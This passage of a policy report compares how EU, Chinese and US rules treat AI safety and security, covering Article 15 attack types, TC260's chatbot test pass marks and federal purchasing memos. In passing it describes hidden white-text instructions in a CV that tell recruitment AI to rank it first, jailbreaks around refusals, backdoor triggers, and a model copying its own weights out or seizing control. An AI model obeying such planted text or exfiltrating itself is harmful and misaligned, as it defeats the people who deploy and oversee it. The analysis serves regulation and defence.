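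The full wording, which the data protection consultancy DATUREX reproduces, names several dangers that are specific to AI. For a camera system that recognises people, they might look like this:

| Named in Article 15 | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Tampering with the training data | Someone adds pictures in which people in red jackets are labelled as background |
| Model poisoning | Tampering with ready-made components used in training | The developer builds on a free image model that has a hidden trigger |
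| Adversarial examples or model evasion | Inputs designed to cause a mistake | An intruder wears a pattern that the model takes for a pile of boxes |
| Confidentiality attacks | Extracting information that should stay private | Someone reconstructs photographs of staff from the model |
| Model flaws | Weaknesses in the model | The model ignores anyone who crawls |

Model flaws differ from the other items on the list because a flaw is a weakness rather than an attack. A model that fails to detect crawling people endangers a worker looking for a dropped screw, and a burglar can exploit the same flaw.

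Article 15 requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties", but it can be unclear who is unauthorised. Suppose a job applicant uploads a file to recruitment software, another kind of high-risk AI under the Act. White text on a white page, invisible to people, tells the software to rank the application first. The company invited applications, so the applicant was allowed to upload the file. But the hidden text is an input designed to cause a mistake, and a provider would be unwise to treat the applicant's permission to upload as a reason not to guard against it.

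Deliberate acts can also fall under Article 9, because the provider must consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The Act defines this as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. This definition does not exclude malicious use, whereas in the industrial standards the phrase usually refers to carelessness, such as a driver taking both hands off the wheel.

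The July amendment gives foreseeable misuse a wider meaning in at least one place. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. A general image generator can fall under the ban if such output is foreseeable and reproducible, and the provider lacks adequate "technical safety measures" and other safeguards. The provider must take foreseeable misuse into account, which the European Union says includes foreseeable attempts to get around the safeguards. Protection against some jailbreaks is therefore a safety measure under this ban. A court need not read Article 9 in the same way, but the amendment makes it harder to argue that foreseeable misuse covers only accidents.

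Even the Act's cybersecurity requirements serve safety, because they exist mainly to protect people outside the system. Recital 66, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, lists risk management separately from "robustness, accuracy and cybersecurity", but justifies all of them as ways to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

### The German, French and Spanish texts

English separates "safety component" from "cybersecurity". The German, French and Spanish versions use the same root for both, and for national security as well:

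| English | German | French | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety component | *Sicherheitsbauteil* | *composant de sécurité* | *componente de seguridad* |
| Safety function | *Sicherheitsfunktion* | *fonction de sécurité* | *función de seguridad* |
| Health and safety | *Gesundheit und Sicherheit* | *santé et sécurité* | *salud y seguridad* |
| Cybersecurity | *Cybersicherheit* | *cybersécurité* | *ciberseguridad* |
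| National security | *nationale Sicherheit* | *sécurité nationale* | *seguridad nacional* |

Medienanstalt RLP (2025), a German media regulator, reproduces the original German definition of a safety component, and Spain's official gazette, the BOE, has the Spanish one. French translators used *sécurité* for both safety and security, although they could have used *sûreté* for one of them. Nuclear engineers in France use *sécurité* to mean protection against malicious acts, so they have to read *composant de sécurité* ("safety component") in almost the opposite sense.

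The prefix "cyber" is the main marker that distinguishes security from safety. The Spanish AI supervisor AESIA has a separate guide to *ciberseguridad* under the Act, so a Spanish company can find the security requirements fairly easily. But the prefix covers only one kind of security. The title of the European Commission's *Cybersicherheitsverordnung 2* (2026), a proposal for a new cybersecurity law, uses *Cybersicherheit* for cybersecurity and plain *Sicherheit* for the security of supply chains. In the German text of the July amendment, published by the Council of the European Union, plain *Sicherheit* appears next to *Gesundheit* (health) and means safety.

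This ambiguity could change what a company has to do. A German software company would naturally say that the waterworks' intrusion detector performs a *Sicherheitsfunktion*, which can mean either a safety function or a security function. Under the original definition, only recital 55 made clear that the detector was not a safety component. The new definition makes the mistake less likely because the function has to reduce risks to *health and safety*. The EU made that change to limit the number of high-risk systems, but it also makes the definition less ambiguous in translation.

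A connected burglar alarm with an AI camera is harder to classify. In English, a threat to the "safety of property" suggests fire or collapse more than theft. In Spanish, protecting *la seguridad de los bienes* easily includes keeping burglars away from them. The alarm also uses radio, and the AI Act's list of EU laws includes the one on radio equipment. Someone who reads only the Spanish text might therefore conclude that the camera is a safety component of a regulated product.

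Suppose the alarm also needs an outside assessment, but only for cybersecurity. Under the amended Article 6, an assessment does not make the product's AI high-risk if it is required solely because of risks other than those to health and safety. The article gives radio interference as an example of such a risk, and cybersecurity would normally be another. But in Spanish, *ciberseguridad* is a kind of *seguridad*, so a literal reading could again produce a different answer.

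A court would probably reject both readings. All the official language versions of an EU law have equal legal force, so when the versions seem to differ, judges compare them and consider the law's purpose. "Health and safety" is also a fixed phrase in European product law, and its meaning doesn't change because a related word appears elsewhere. Context should therefore settle both cases, although the company may need legal advice to establish this.

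### How two product laws fit with the AI Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/2847*) sets cybersecurity requirements for most hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. Manufacturers must assess the risks, fix vulnerabilities and provide security updates.

High-risk AI in a product covered by the Cyber Resilience Act could have to satisfy both that law and the AI Act. To avoid duplicate checks, the Cyber Resilience Act treats a system that meets its conditions as complying with the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. One condition is that the manufacturer's declaration demonstrates the level of protection the AI Act requires, so good passwords and regular updates would not be enough if the manufacturer had ignored adversarial examples.

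The shortcut does not cover accuracy or robustness. A manufacturer with excellent protection against hackers may still have to show that its camera recognises people in the rain.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which replaces an older directive in January 2027, includes security in its health and safety requirements. Where the risks call for it, manufacturers must design control systems to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties leading to a hazardous situation". IEC 61508, by contrast, recommends analysing such threats.

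Without the July amendment, high-risk AI in machinery would have had to meet the AI Act's requirements directly. It now falls under the Machinery Regulation instead, and the Commission has to add corresponding AI requirements to that regulation. EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, explains that a manufacturer should in principle no longer need separate assessments for its AI safety component and the complete machine.

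The Commission has to write these new rules as "health and safety requirements" that reflect the relevant parts of the AI Act, including Article 15. So the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement should reappear in machinery law as a health and safety requirement.

### A camera that stops a robot

Suppose a camera system in a factory stops a robot arm when somebody comes within two metres, using a machine-learning model to detect people. Recital 47, reproduced in DATUREX's *Recital 47*, mentions autonomous robots in manufacturing when it explains why AI in products can create safety risks.

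The camera system is a safety component because its purpose is to prevent injuries. It is high-risk only if it also needs an outside assessment. The Machinery Regulation requires one for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. It doesn't define that phrase, and a manufacturer could argue that a model frozen before sale no longer evolves. We assume here that the camera needs the assessment and is therefore high-risk.

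One evening, half the lamps fail. A worker in dark overalls walks towards the robot, the model detects only floor, and the arm breaks the worker's wrist. Nobody intended the injury, and dim light in a factory is easy to foresee. Under the AI Act, this case concerns risk management and robustness. The manufacturer should have tested the camera in poor light, told customers how much light it needs, and made the robot stop whenever the picture was too dark to detect people reliably.

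Now suppose the lamps work, but a saboteur has swapped the worker's jacket for one with a printed pattern that the model mistakes for a stack of boxes. The worker suffers the same injury, but this time the cause is an adversarial example, which Article 15 puts under cybersecurity. Stopping the robot in dim light would not have helped, because the picture was bright and clear. Tests in different lighting would not have revealed the problem either, so somebody would have had to look for patterns that fool the model.

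A laser scanner that measures distance could have prevented both accidents, because it works without lamps and is unaffected by printed patterns. The manufacturer may have to analyse accidents and attacks separately, but it can use one remedy for both.

Suppose the robot keeps stopping and the team is behind schedule, so a worker tapes a photograph of an empty floor over the lens. This falls between the earlier cases because the worker deceives the camera on purpose, but is allowed in the factory and doesn't want anyone to get hurt. Machine designers have long had to consider people who disable guards to save time, so this fits foreseeable misuse better than a cyberattack. It is probably also more likely than the printed jacket.

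| What happens | Corresponding idea in the AI Act | Machinery Regulation | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dim light hides a worker | Risk management and robustness | Reliable control system | Not relevant |
| A worker tapes a photograph over the lens | Foreseeable misuse | Foreseeable misuse | Probably not relevant |
| A saboteur uses a printed pattern | Cybersecurity | Malicious attempt | Possibly relevant |
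| A hacker changes the camera's software | Cybersecurity | Malicious attempt | Relevant |

The second column lists ideas because Articles 9 and 15 no longer apply directly to AI in machinery. The change also affects the cybersecurity shortcut, because that shortcut only satisfies Article 15. Unless the Commission adds something similar to the machinery rules, the camera's manufacturer cannot assume that its Cyber Resilience Act paperwork will be enough.

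The two laws also require reports for different events. The AI Act defines a "serious incident" by its result, such as a death, serious harm to somebody's health or serious damage to property. A serious enough injury would therefore count whether the dim lamps or the printed jacket caused it. The Cyber Resilience Act requires a manufacturer to send a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, even if nobody has been hurt. A hacker who switches off the camera while the factory is empty could therefore trigger a security report without causing a serious incident under the AI Act.

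### Standards and deadlines

A manufacturer would normally look to a standard for how much testing is enough. A product that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding part of the law. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to write such standards for high-risk AI. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the two bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and a later one of August 2025.

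They have kept risk management, robustness and cybersecurity in separate documents:

| Document | Subject | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published that month |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | In development |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | In development |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | In development |

When these standards are ready, a company that follows only the robustness standard will be presumed to comply for the dim light but not for the printed jacket. Missing standards can also affect how a product gets approved. Under some product laws, a manufacturer that follows harmonised standards can assess its own product instead of paying an outside body. If the product contains high-risk AI, the amended Act allows this only when standards or official specifications cover all of the Act's requirements for the system, including cybersecurity.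 A manufacturer could therefore need an outside assessor because the security standard is late, even if every safety standard is finished.

The existing general security standard for AI does not fill this gap. In April 2025 the European telecommunications standards body ETSI published TS 104 223, a baseline for securing AI models and systems. According to the trade site CASADOMO (2025), its 13 principles expand into 72 more detailed ones across five phases of a system's life. ETSI later developed it into a European standard, EN 304 223. Following the standard is sensible preparation for Article 15, but it creates no presumption of compliance unless the EU cites the standard for that purpose.

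The missing standards were one reason for postponing the rules on high-risk AI. The main dates are now:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Reporting under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act rules for high-risk uses such as critical infrastructure and recruitment |
| 11 December 2027 | The rest of the Cyber Resilience Act |
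| 2 August 2028 | AI Act rules for high-risk AI in other regulated products, and the latest date for the new AI requirements for machinery |

The robot's control system will therefore have to withstand foreseeable malicious attempts up to 18 months before the detailed AI requirements for machinery apply. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers may use those written for the AI Act. These are still unfinished drafts, so the camera's manufacturer is waiting for them like everyone else.

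### "Safety and security" for general-purpose models

The AI Act sets separate obligations for providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Providers of the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce large-scale "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. European Parliament Research notes that, as of October 2026, the Commission had not requested harmonised standards for these obligations. The Commission instead points companies to a voluntary Code of Practice, but following it does not create a presumption of compliance.

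The Code, published in July 2025, has a chapter called "Safety and Security". Companies that follow it have to consider at least four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. The first two concern people who use a model to do harm, so safety in the Code covers more than accidents.

The chapter then separates "safety mitigations" from "security mitigations":

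| Problem | Where the Code deals with it |
|---|---|
| A model could help a customer make a nerve agent | Safety mitigations, such as training it to refuse |
| A user gets around the refusal with a jailbreak | Safety mitigations, which have to withstand such attempts |
| A thief copies the model's weights | Security mitigations |
| An employee leaks the weights | Security mitigations |
| The model copies its own weights out of the company | Security mitigations, as an insider threat |

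A company tests whether a model has dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help make a weapon, as part of its risk analysis. This testing falls under neither safety nor security, but its results inform the measures for both. If the model is dangerous, the company has more reason to train it to refuse harmful requests and to guard its weights.

The Code broadly distinguishes safety from security by what each measure protects. Safety mitigations limit the harm a model does to the world, and security mitigations protect the model from theft and unauthorised access. This is close to Bloomfield and Rushby's distinction by the direction of harm. The exception is a model that exfiltrates its own weights, because it is both the source of the threat and the thing that needs protecting.

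Two parts of the EU's rules therefore classify jailbreaks differently. Article 15 treats an input designed to make a high-risk system fail as a cybersecurity problem, while the Code puts resistance to jailbreaks under safety. Lin and colleagues would call both security problems.

The Code puts jailbreaks under safety, which matters in practice because it exempts some models from the security commitment. If anyone can download a more capable model, a company that signs the Code doesn't have to guard the weights of its weaker one to the same standard. That is reasonable, since a thief would gain little by stealing them. But a chatbot built on the weaker model may have millions of users, and some of them will try to jailbreak it. If the Code had put jailbreaks under security, the exemption would have covered them too.

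## What do China's AI standards require under the word anquan?

Since 29 February 2024, a technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), has set exact numbers for how much testing a chatbot needs. European manufacturers are still waiting for standards that specify how much testing is enough for an AI system. The Chinese document supports the country's 2023 rules for generative AI, under which companies file their services with the authorities. A company assesses its chatbot against the document, or hires somebody to do so, and submits a report.

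The word *anquan*, which can mean safety or security, appears in the document's Chinese title and throughout its text. The requirements under that word range from political censorship to computer chips.

### The 31 risks

An appendix to the document lists 31 *anquan* risks that training data and answers can contain, in five groups:

| Group | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violating "core socialist values" | 8 | Inciting subversion or separatism, promoting terrorism, pornography, false and harmful information |
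| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets, unfair competition |
| Violating other people's rights | 7 | Endangering someone's health, defamation, invading privacy |
| Falling short in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or unhelpful answers in fields such as medicine |

The "core socialist values" are the Communist Party's official list of virtues, such as patriotism and harmony. An industrial safety engineer would recognise danger to health and wrong medical answers as safety problems, but probably little else on the document's list. A cybersecurity specialist would recognise even less, because the list covers what a model says, and the document discusses attacks on the model elsewhere.

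### The tests and their pass marks

Testing starts before a company has collected any data. It samples each source, such as a website, and has to leave the source alone if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", which mainly means the first 29 risks. After collecting the data, it checks again. Further tests cover the training data as a whole and the finished model:

| What the company tests | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
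|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96% free of all 31 risks |
| Training data, checked with software | 10% of the data | 98% free of all 31 risks |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

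The company has to reach 90% in each of three checks of the answers, one by people, one by keyword matching and one by a classification model (software that sorts text into categories).

Companies write their own test questions. The document recommends at least 2,000 questions for the main test, updated monthly, and a list of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly. The list should include at least 200 keywords for each political risk and at least 100 for each kind of discrimination. The document sets no minimum for the other 14 risks, which include endangering someone's health.

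The test questions are spread more evenly, with at least 50 for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and 20 for each of the rest, but a single pass mark covers them all. If a company wrote exactly 2,000 questions, with only the minimum of 20 about endangering health, a model that gave dangerous answers to those 20 and good answers to everything else would score about 99% and pass. The eight political risks need at least 400 questions, so a model that failed all of those would have an expected score of at most about 80% and would fail. A company that worries about health can write more questions on it, but the pass mark gives it little reason to do so.

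A 90% pass mark is low by industrial standards. An emergency shutdown that failed one time in ten would be at the bottom of SIL 1, the weakest safety integrity level in IEC 61508. The comparison is a little unfair, because companies choose test questions that are likely to produce bad answers, and most users ask about other things.

With only the first refusal test, a company could pass by making its chatbot refuse to discuss politics at all. The second test prevents this, because the questions a general chatbot should answer have to cover China's political system, image, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. The chatbot therefore has to discuss these subjects without saying anything on the list of risks.

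### Four kinds of protection

The whole document, including the parts without pass marks, can be sorted roughly by what each requirement protects:

| Purpose | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Content control | Filter the training data, refuse questions meant to draw out banned content, suspend users who keep entering it |
| Preventing harm to users | Let parents limit children's use, add protection for medical and counselling services, reduce factual errors |
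| Data protection | Get consent before training on personal information, let users opt out of having their chats used for training |
| Cybersecurity | Watch for malicious inputs, audit the code, keep the computers used for training separate from those that run the service |

Some of the rules set numerical limits. Users must be able to reach the opt-out in about four clicks. A user who enters banned content three times in a row, or five times in a day, faces suspension.

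A few requirements don't fit any of the four, including those on copyright and a requirement that companies assess whether their supply of chips and software is stable. If a foreign government cuts off chip sales to China, the loss of supply is an *anquan* problem even though nobody has been hacked or injured.

Zhao's proposal to write *anbao* for security and keep *anquan* for safety would be easy to apply to the last row of the table. It would be harder to apply to the first row, because a chatbot can produce a separatist slogan by accident or because a user deliberately tried to get one.

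Every pass mark concerns content. Content failures include leaked personal information and dangerous health advice, so the marks do not measure political obedience alone. For cybersecurity, a company needs only to show that it monitors inputs and audits its code, and does not have to detect any particular share of attacks.

The document also tells companies to pay close attention to long-term risks, including AI that may be able to deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. AI safety researchers in London or San Francisco would recognise these concerns, but the document sets no specific test for them. A question about weapons might count under terrorism or "other content prohibited by laws", but a company could reach every pass mark without checking whether its model can copy itself.

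### From technical document to national standard

On 25 April 2025 China's market regulator and its standards administration issued GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard based on the document. It appears in English as SAMR's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) and took effect that November. "GB/T" means the standard is recommended, but it is meant to support the filing of chatbots, so companies have a strong reason to follow it.

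The 31 risks stayed almost word for word the same. The main changes are in how firmly the text requires each test, and in what it covers besides content:

| Subject | Technical document, 2024 | National standard, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% pass mark for answers | Required | Required |
| Pass marks for training data and refusals | Required | In an appendix "for reference" |
| Question banks and keyword list | In the main text | In an appendix "for reference" |
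| Users who keep entering banned content | Suspension after three in a row or five in a day | Company sets the limits |
| Long-term risks, such as deception and self-copying | Companies must pay attention | Not mentioned |
| Supply of chips and software | Companies must assess it | Not mentioned |
| Backdoors in the model | Not mentioned | Regular checks |
| Models that run on a phone or other device | Not mentioned | Keyword filter, logs and updates |

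The standard adds regular checks for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave when used. It also lists data theft and adversarial attacks among the inputs to watch for. Both bring it closer to what English-speaking engineers call security. The new appendix also calls for companies to write test questions for images, audio and video, and in every language their service supports.

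The rules for phones combine several meanings of *anquan* in one piece of software. Each device needs what the English translation calls a "security module", which screens the model's answers with a keyword list and keeps logs. Much of the module's job is to stop the owner's chatbot from producing forbidden content, although its name could suggest protection against viruses.

It is harder to tell why the long-term risks were removed. They may have been dropped because they were difficult to assess, rather than because officials had lost interest in them. The standard's appendix lists the evidence an assessor should look for under each requirement, and ends with a verdict of compliant or non-compliant. An assessor would find it difficult to judge compliance with an instruction to "pay close attention" to AI that copies itself. Five months later the same committee wrote about the subject at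 greater length in a different publication, which suggests that it was still worried.

Assessors may also not yet be able to carry out the new security checks fully. CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) reports comments made in September 2026, ten months after the standard took effect, by Wang Zhiwei of the Chinese internet regulator's data and technology centre. Wang said that China still lacked routine professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of a model's guardrails. The tests for banned content, which have had numerical requirements from the start, seem to have no comparable gaps.

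It is uncertain how closely companies follow these requirements. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University that translates Chinese policy documents, doubts that companies rushing to release new models will heed all the guidelines. It also complains that China's standards body often publishes the full text of standards months late. The national standard, for example, appeared online on 30 June, more than two months after its official issue date.

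### "Safety" or "security" in English

All the Chinese titles use *anquan*, so whoever translates them has to choose. The results differ even when the Chinese authors do it themselves:

| Publication | Authors' own English title | Other English titles |
|---|---|---|
| Technical document, 2024 | Basic *security* requirements | Basic *Safety* Requirements (CSET), Basic *Security* Requirements (SESEC) |
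| National standard, 2025 | Basic *security* requirements | Basic *Safety* Requirements (CSET) |
| Governance framework, 2024 to 2026 | AI *Safety* Governance Framework | |

The English title of the national standard is on the cover of the Chinese original. *China Issued the Technical Document on Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, also uses "security". TC260, the committee responsible for all three publications, therefore chose "security" for tests of what chatbots say and "safety" for a framework that also covers hackers, stolen models and export controls. An engineer who knew only the definitions in international standards might have swapped the two words.

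In a note to both translations, CSET says it chose "safety" because the texts mainly discuss accidents and unforeseen problems, not deliberate abuse or sabotage. This reasoning fits the requirements on factual errors and biased data better than it fits the refusal tests, where many questions imitate a user who wants a banned answer. CSET's own overview describes an earlier draft of the standard as primarily concerned with content the Communist Party finds objectionable. Neither "safety" nor "security" describes that concern well. "Content control" would be clearer, but it would be a poor translation of anquan.

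The 2025 standard requires companies to separate the computers that train a model from those that run it. CSET's translation labels this requirement "Model Environment Security" in the main text and "Model Environment Safety" in the appendix.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

The third publication in the table, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), covers much more than chatbots. It came out in September 2024 as guidance for developers, users and government agencies. SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) notes that the English text comes from the committee itself, so its wording is official. The English text mostly uses "safety", but one heading is "Safety and security risks", and the discussion of AI errors in areas such as self-driving and medical diagnosis warns of "security threats to users' personal safety".

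Version 1.0 divides risks into those inherent in the technology and those that come from using it. The first group includes bias, invented facts, adversarial attacks, stolen models and foreign governments cutting off the supply of chips. The second includes office staff pasting secrets into a chatbot, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and "cognitive warfare", meaning propaganda and interference from abroad. The list ends with ethical risks, the last two being changing attitudes to employment and fertility, and the risk that AI might copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans.

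The committee published version 2.0 in September 2025. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, it added a third group for wider effects on society and the environment, and five grades of risk from low to extremely serious. The grade depends on how intelligent the system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, describe the main additions in more detail. Some of these risks were already in version 1.0 in a shorter form:

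| Risk | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source models | Flaws in one model can spread to others built on it | Also makes it easier for criminals to train "malicious models" |
| Jobs | AI changes traditional views on employment | Demand for traditional labour falls significantly |
| Resources and energy | Not a separate risk | Pressure on supplies |
| Emotional dependence | Not a separate risk | People grow attached to AI that acts like a person |
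| Weapons | AI helps non-experts design and make them | Terrorists could also look up knowledge that models absorbed in training |
| Loss of human control | AI might try to seize power | Humans should keep the final decision, with circuit breakers for extreme situations |

The weapons section is more detailed in version 2.0, and Sheehan and Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace treat it as a significant development. But one of the countermeasures they quote from it, keeping sensitive data about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training, was in version 1.0 in almost the same words. The advice on human control changed more. Version 1.0 had no technical measure aimed specifically at an AI that tries to take power, whereas version 2.0 put human control first in a new appendix on trustworthy AI.

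The framework is not binding. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn it into standards faster than the United States turns such guidance into rules, and some evidence supports this. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 had drafted a plan of the standards needed to implement it. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard on grading risks.

### Do China and the West mean the same thing?

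Researchers disagree about how much Chinese and Western ideas of AI safety have in common. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, argues that Western worries about catastrophic AI are spreading in China. Prominent computer scientists were the first in China to voice them. In 2021 Wen Gao, who had lectured the Party's Politburo on AI, co-wrote a paper on the danger of machines that improve themselves beyond human control. In 2023 Andrew Yao, probably China's most respected computer scientist, signed a warning that AI could contribute to human extinction.

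Sheehan finds signs of the same concern in government. A science ministry committee wrote in 2021 that AI should always be under human control, and President Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative repeated this in October 2023. A few weeks later China signed the Bletchley Park summit declaration, though Sheehan notes that it may have done so only to keep its place in international talks.

Sheehan looks most closely at a clause from July 2024, in which the Party's leaders called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The word translated as "safety" is *anquan*, which is ambiguous, so Sheehan used the surrounding text to interpret it. The clause comes in a passage on public security, after food and drug safety and the control of biological risks, while the leaders address AI-generated content in another section. Sheehan concludes that they meant large-scale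 dangers to the public and not censorship. Using context this way is good practice, but it doesn't show which dangers they had in mind. A later official explanation mentioned jobs and privacy rather than machines escaping control, though an article in the Party's newspaper came closer to Western concerns.

Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese media and politics, objected a year later. In December 2024, 17 Chinese AI companies had signed a pledge on AI *anquan*, translated in its English version as "AI safety and security", and some Western researchers saw it as a sign of agreement. Colville notes that ten of the companies also helped write the national standard, which puts political risks first. On this view, the standard is a better guide than the pledge to what the companies mean by *anquan*.

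Colville also looked at sample test questions that one of the standard's drafting bodies had helped to write. The questions treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to the state, and efforts to preserve Uyghur culture as a threat to national unity. Colville then asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's named none and praised the government's work instead. Alibaba's recommended some, along with government-sponsored initiatives.

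The sample questions were marketed as a supplement to the standard and are not part of it, and a few questions to three chatbots cannot show how Chinese models behave in general. The answers do fit the pair of refusal tests, because a chatbot that replies with praise for the government has neither refused nor produced any content on the list of risks.

Colville goes too far in suggesting that the standard's questions have little to do with ordinary dangers such as suicide or radicalisation. The standard's 31 risks include terrorism, extremism and harm to physical or mental health. But the keyword minimums support Colville's main argument. The minimums for individual risks total 2,500 keywords, of which 1,600 are for the political group and none are for health.

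The two sides partly agree. Sheehan and Singer write that political content has driven China's binding AI rules so far, and that this is unlikely to change. Colville thinks scientists are right to discuss catastrophic risks with their Chinese counterparts. They disagree mostly about which texts matter. The standard is better evidence of what companies have to do, while the framework is better evidence of what China's experts worry about. Between February 2024 and September 2025, the standard lost its clause on long-term risks and the framework expanded its coverage of them.

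"Loss of control" can have a broader meaning in Chinese texts than in English ones. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, uses the phrase to mean either that a system no longer follows human intentions or that people can no longer manage it. Western researchers use it in much the same way. But version 2.0 also applies it to terrorists obtaining knowledge about weapons, which is misuse of an AI system that may be working perfectly.

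### Chinese statements in 2026

Chinese officials have since become much more explicit about AI escaping human control. TC260 released version 3.0 of the framework on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). In the preface to *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the committee warns that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace, and that people need to watch whether its progress will go beyond their ability to predict and control it. Version 1.0 had described loss of control only as a future risk.

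Version 3.0 also has a new appendix on agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. On the state television programme *News 1+1*, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng said that agents' online actions can now affect the physical world. Wen also said that the framework is still not mandatory, but that regulators could use it to assess the companies they supervise.

The strongest warning appeared in November in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. An essay under the name Qing Yuan (2026) states that the most advanced models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints, and that AI could develop goals of its own and threaten human survival. Qing Yuan calls this threat a "major *anquan* risk", and also uses *anquan* for protecting water and electricity supplies against AI-assisted attacks. Qing Yuan accuses certain countries of *fan anquanhua*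 (泛安全化), or treating everything as a matter of national security, because they restrict exports of AI technology.

These statements support Sheehan's argument more strongly than anything available in 2024. An official journal has now discussed human survival, so it would be hard to argue that *anquan* in Chinese AI policy refers only to political control. The statements don't refute Colville's argument, which was about priorities and what companies have to test. The national standard lists 31 risks, none of which is an AI escaping human control, and its 90% pass mark applies only to those risks.

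The *Qiushi* essay acknowledges that countries understand *anquan* differently and complains that this makes their standards hard to reconcile. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) recommends "AI safety in parallel", which it calls modest and pragmatic. Working in parallel helps because neither government has to accept the other's definition first. For example, both could test whether a model copies itself to another computer, and China could continue to call this *anquan*.

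## What do public buyers of AI ask for?

Governments buy AI as well as regulate it, and as buyers they can demand evidence that no law requires. To put "safe and secure AI" in a contract, someone has to turn the phrase into specific tests, documents and signatures.

Suppose the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals, wants an assistant that reads radiologists' reports and flags patients who need urgent follow-up. The assistant uses a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots. The assistant might overlook a tumour, hackers might use it to steal patients' records, and its developer might answer to a hostile government. Several purchasing documents apply, and each covers different risks.

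### What the White House budget office requires

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells federal agencies how to buy and use AI. Its purchasing memo, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), opens by restating that agencies must use "safe and secure" AI. The memo defines neither word, but some of its detailed requirements are stricter than the phrase suggests.

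Agencies must test competing products as far as practicable before choosing one, and the contract must let them continue testing afterwards. An agency's own independent tests have to use data that resembles real use and that the vendor should not be able to see. The VA, for example, could use old radiology reports from patients whose later diagnoses it knows. If the vendor had those reports, it could train the assistant on the answers.

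Before the system goes live, an agency official must formally approve its cybersecurity by granting an "authorization to operate" under the government's existing information security rules. The purchasing memo has no equivalent approval for safety, but it requires contracts to comply with a companion memo on how agencies use AI.

That companion, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), requires the most evidence of safety in use. Its main requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. It presumes that AI used to diagnose patients, control traffic or move heavy robots is high-impact. The VA would therefore have to test the assistant before deployment, write an impact assessment, monitor the results, train the staff who use it and keep people in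 charge of it.

The VA would largely check its own AI. The independent reviewer of the impact assessment must come from inside the agency but not from the team that developed the system, and another official signs to accept the risk. The agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risk or unacceptably impede critical work, but must tell OMB within 30 days. The memo also sets no acceptable failure rate. An agency needs a plan to stop using AI that does not perform at "an appropriate level", whereas the safety integrity levels in IEC 61508 would set a numerical limit on how often an emergency shutdown could fail.

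OMB's previous memo, from the Biden administration, had separate categories for "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" AI. The safety category included threats to classified information, which most engineers would call a security matter. The current memo combines the two categories, so officials no longer have to decide which one applies to a system. The Federation of American Scientists, a research organisation, finds that the current memo is similar to the old one in parts but more flexible. The federation had earlier found that agencies and vendors can struggle to tell when in a purchase they should assess the risks.

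The current memo nearly separates safety from security by the direction of harm. Its "risks from the use of AI" include wrong answers, answers that help people do deliberate harm, and attacks that trick a model into misclassifying something, but not risks to the confidentiality of the data used to train or run the model. If the assistant misses a tumour because somebody tampered with a report, that is therefore a risk from its use, but the theft of a report is not.

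### "Safety filters" as a possible source of bias

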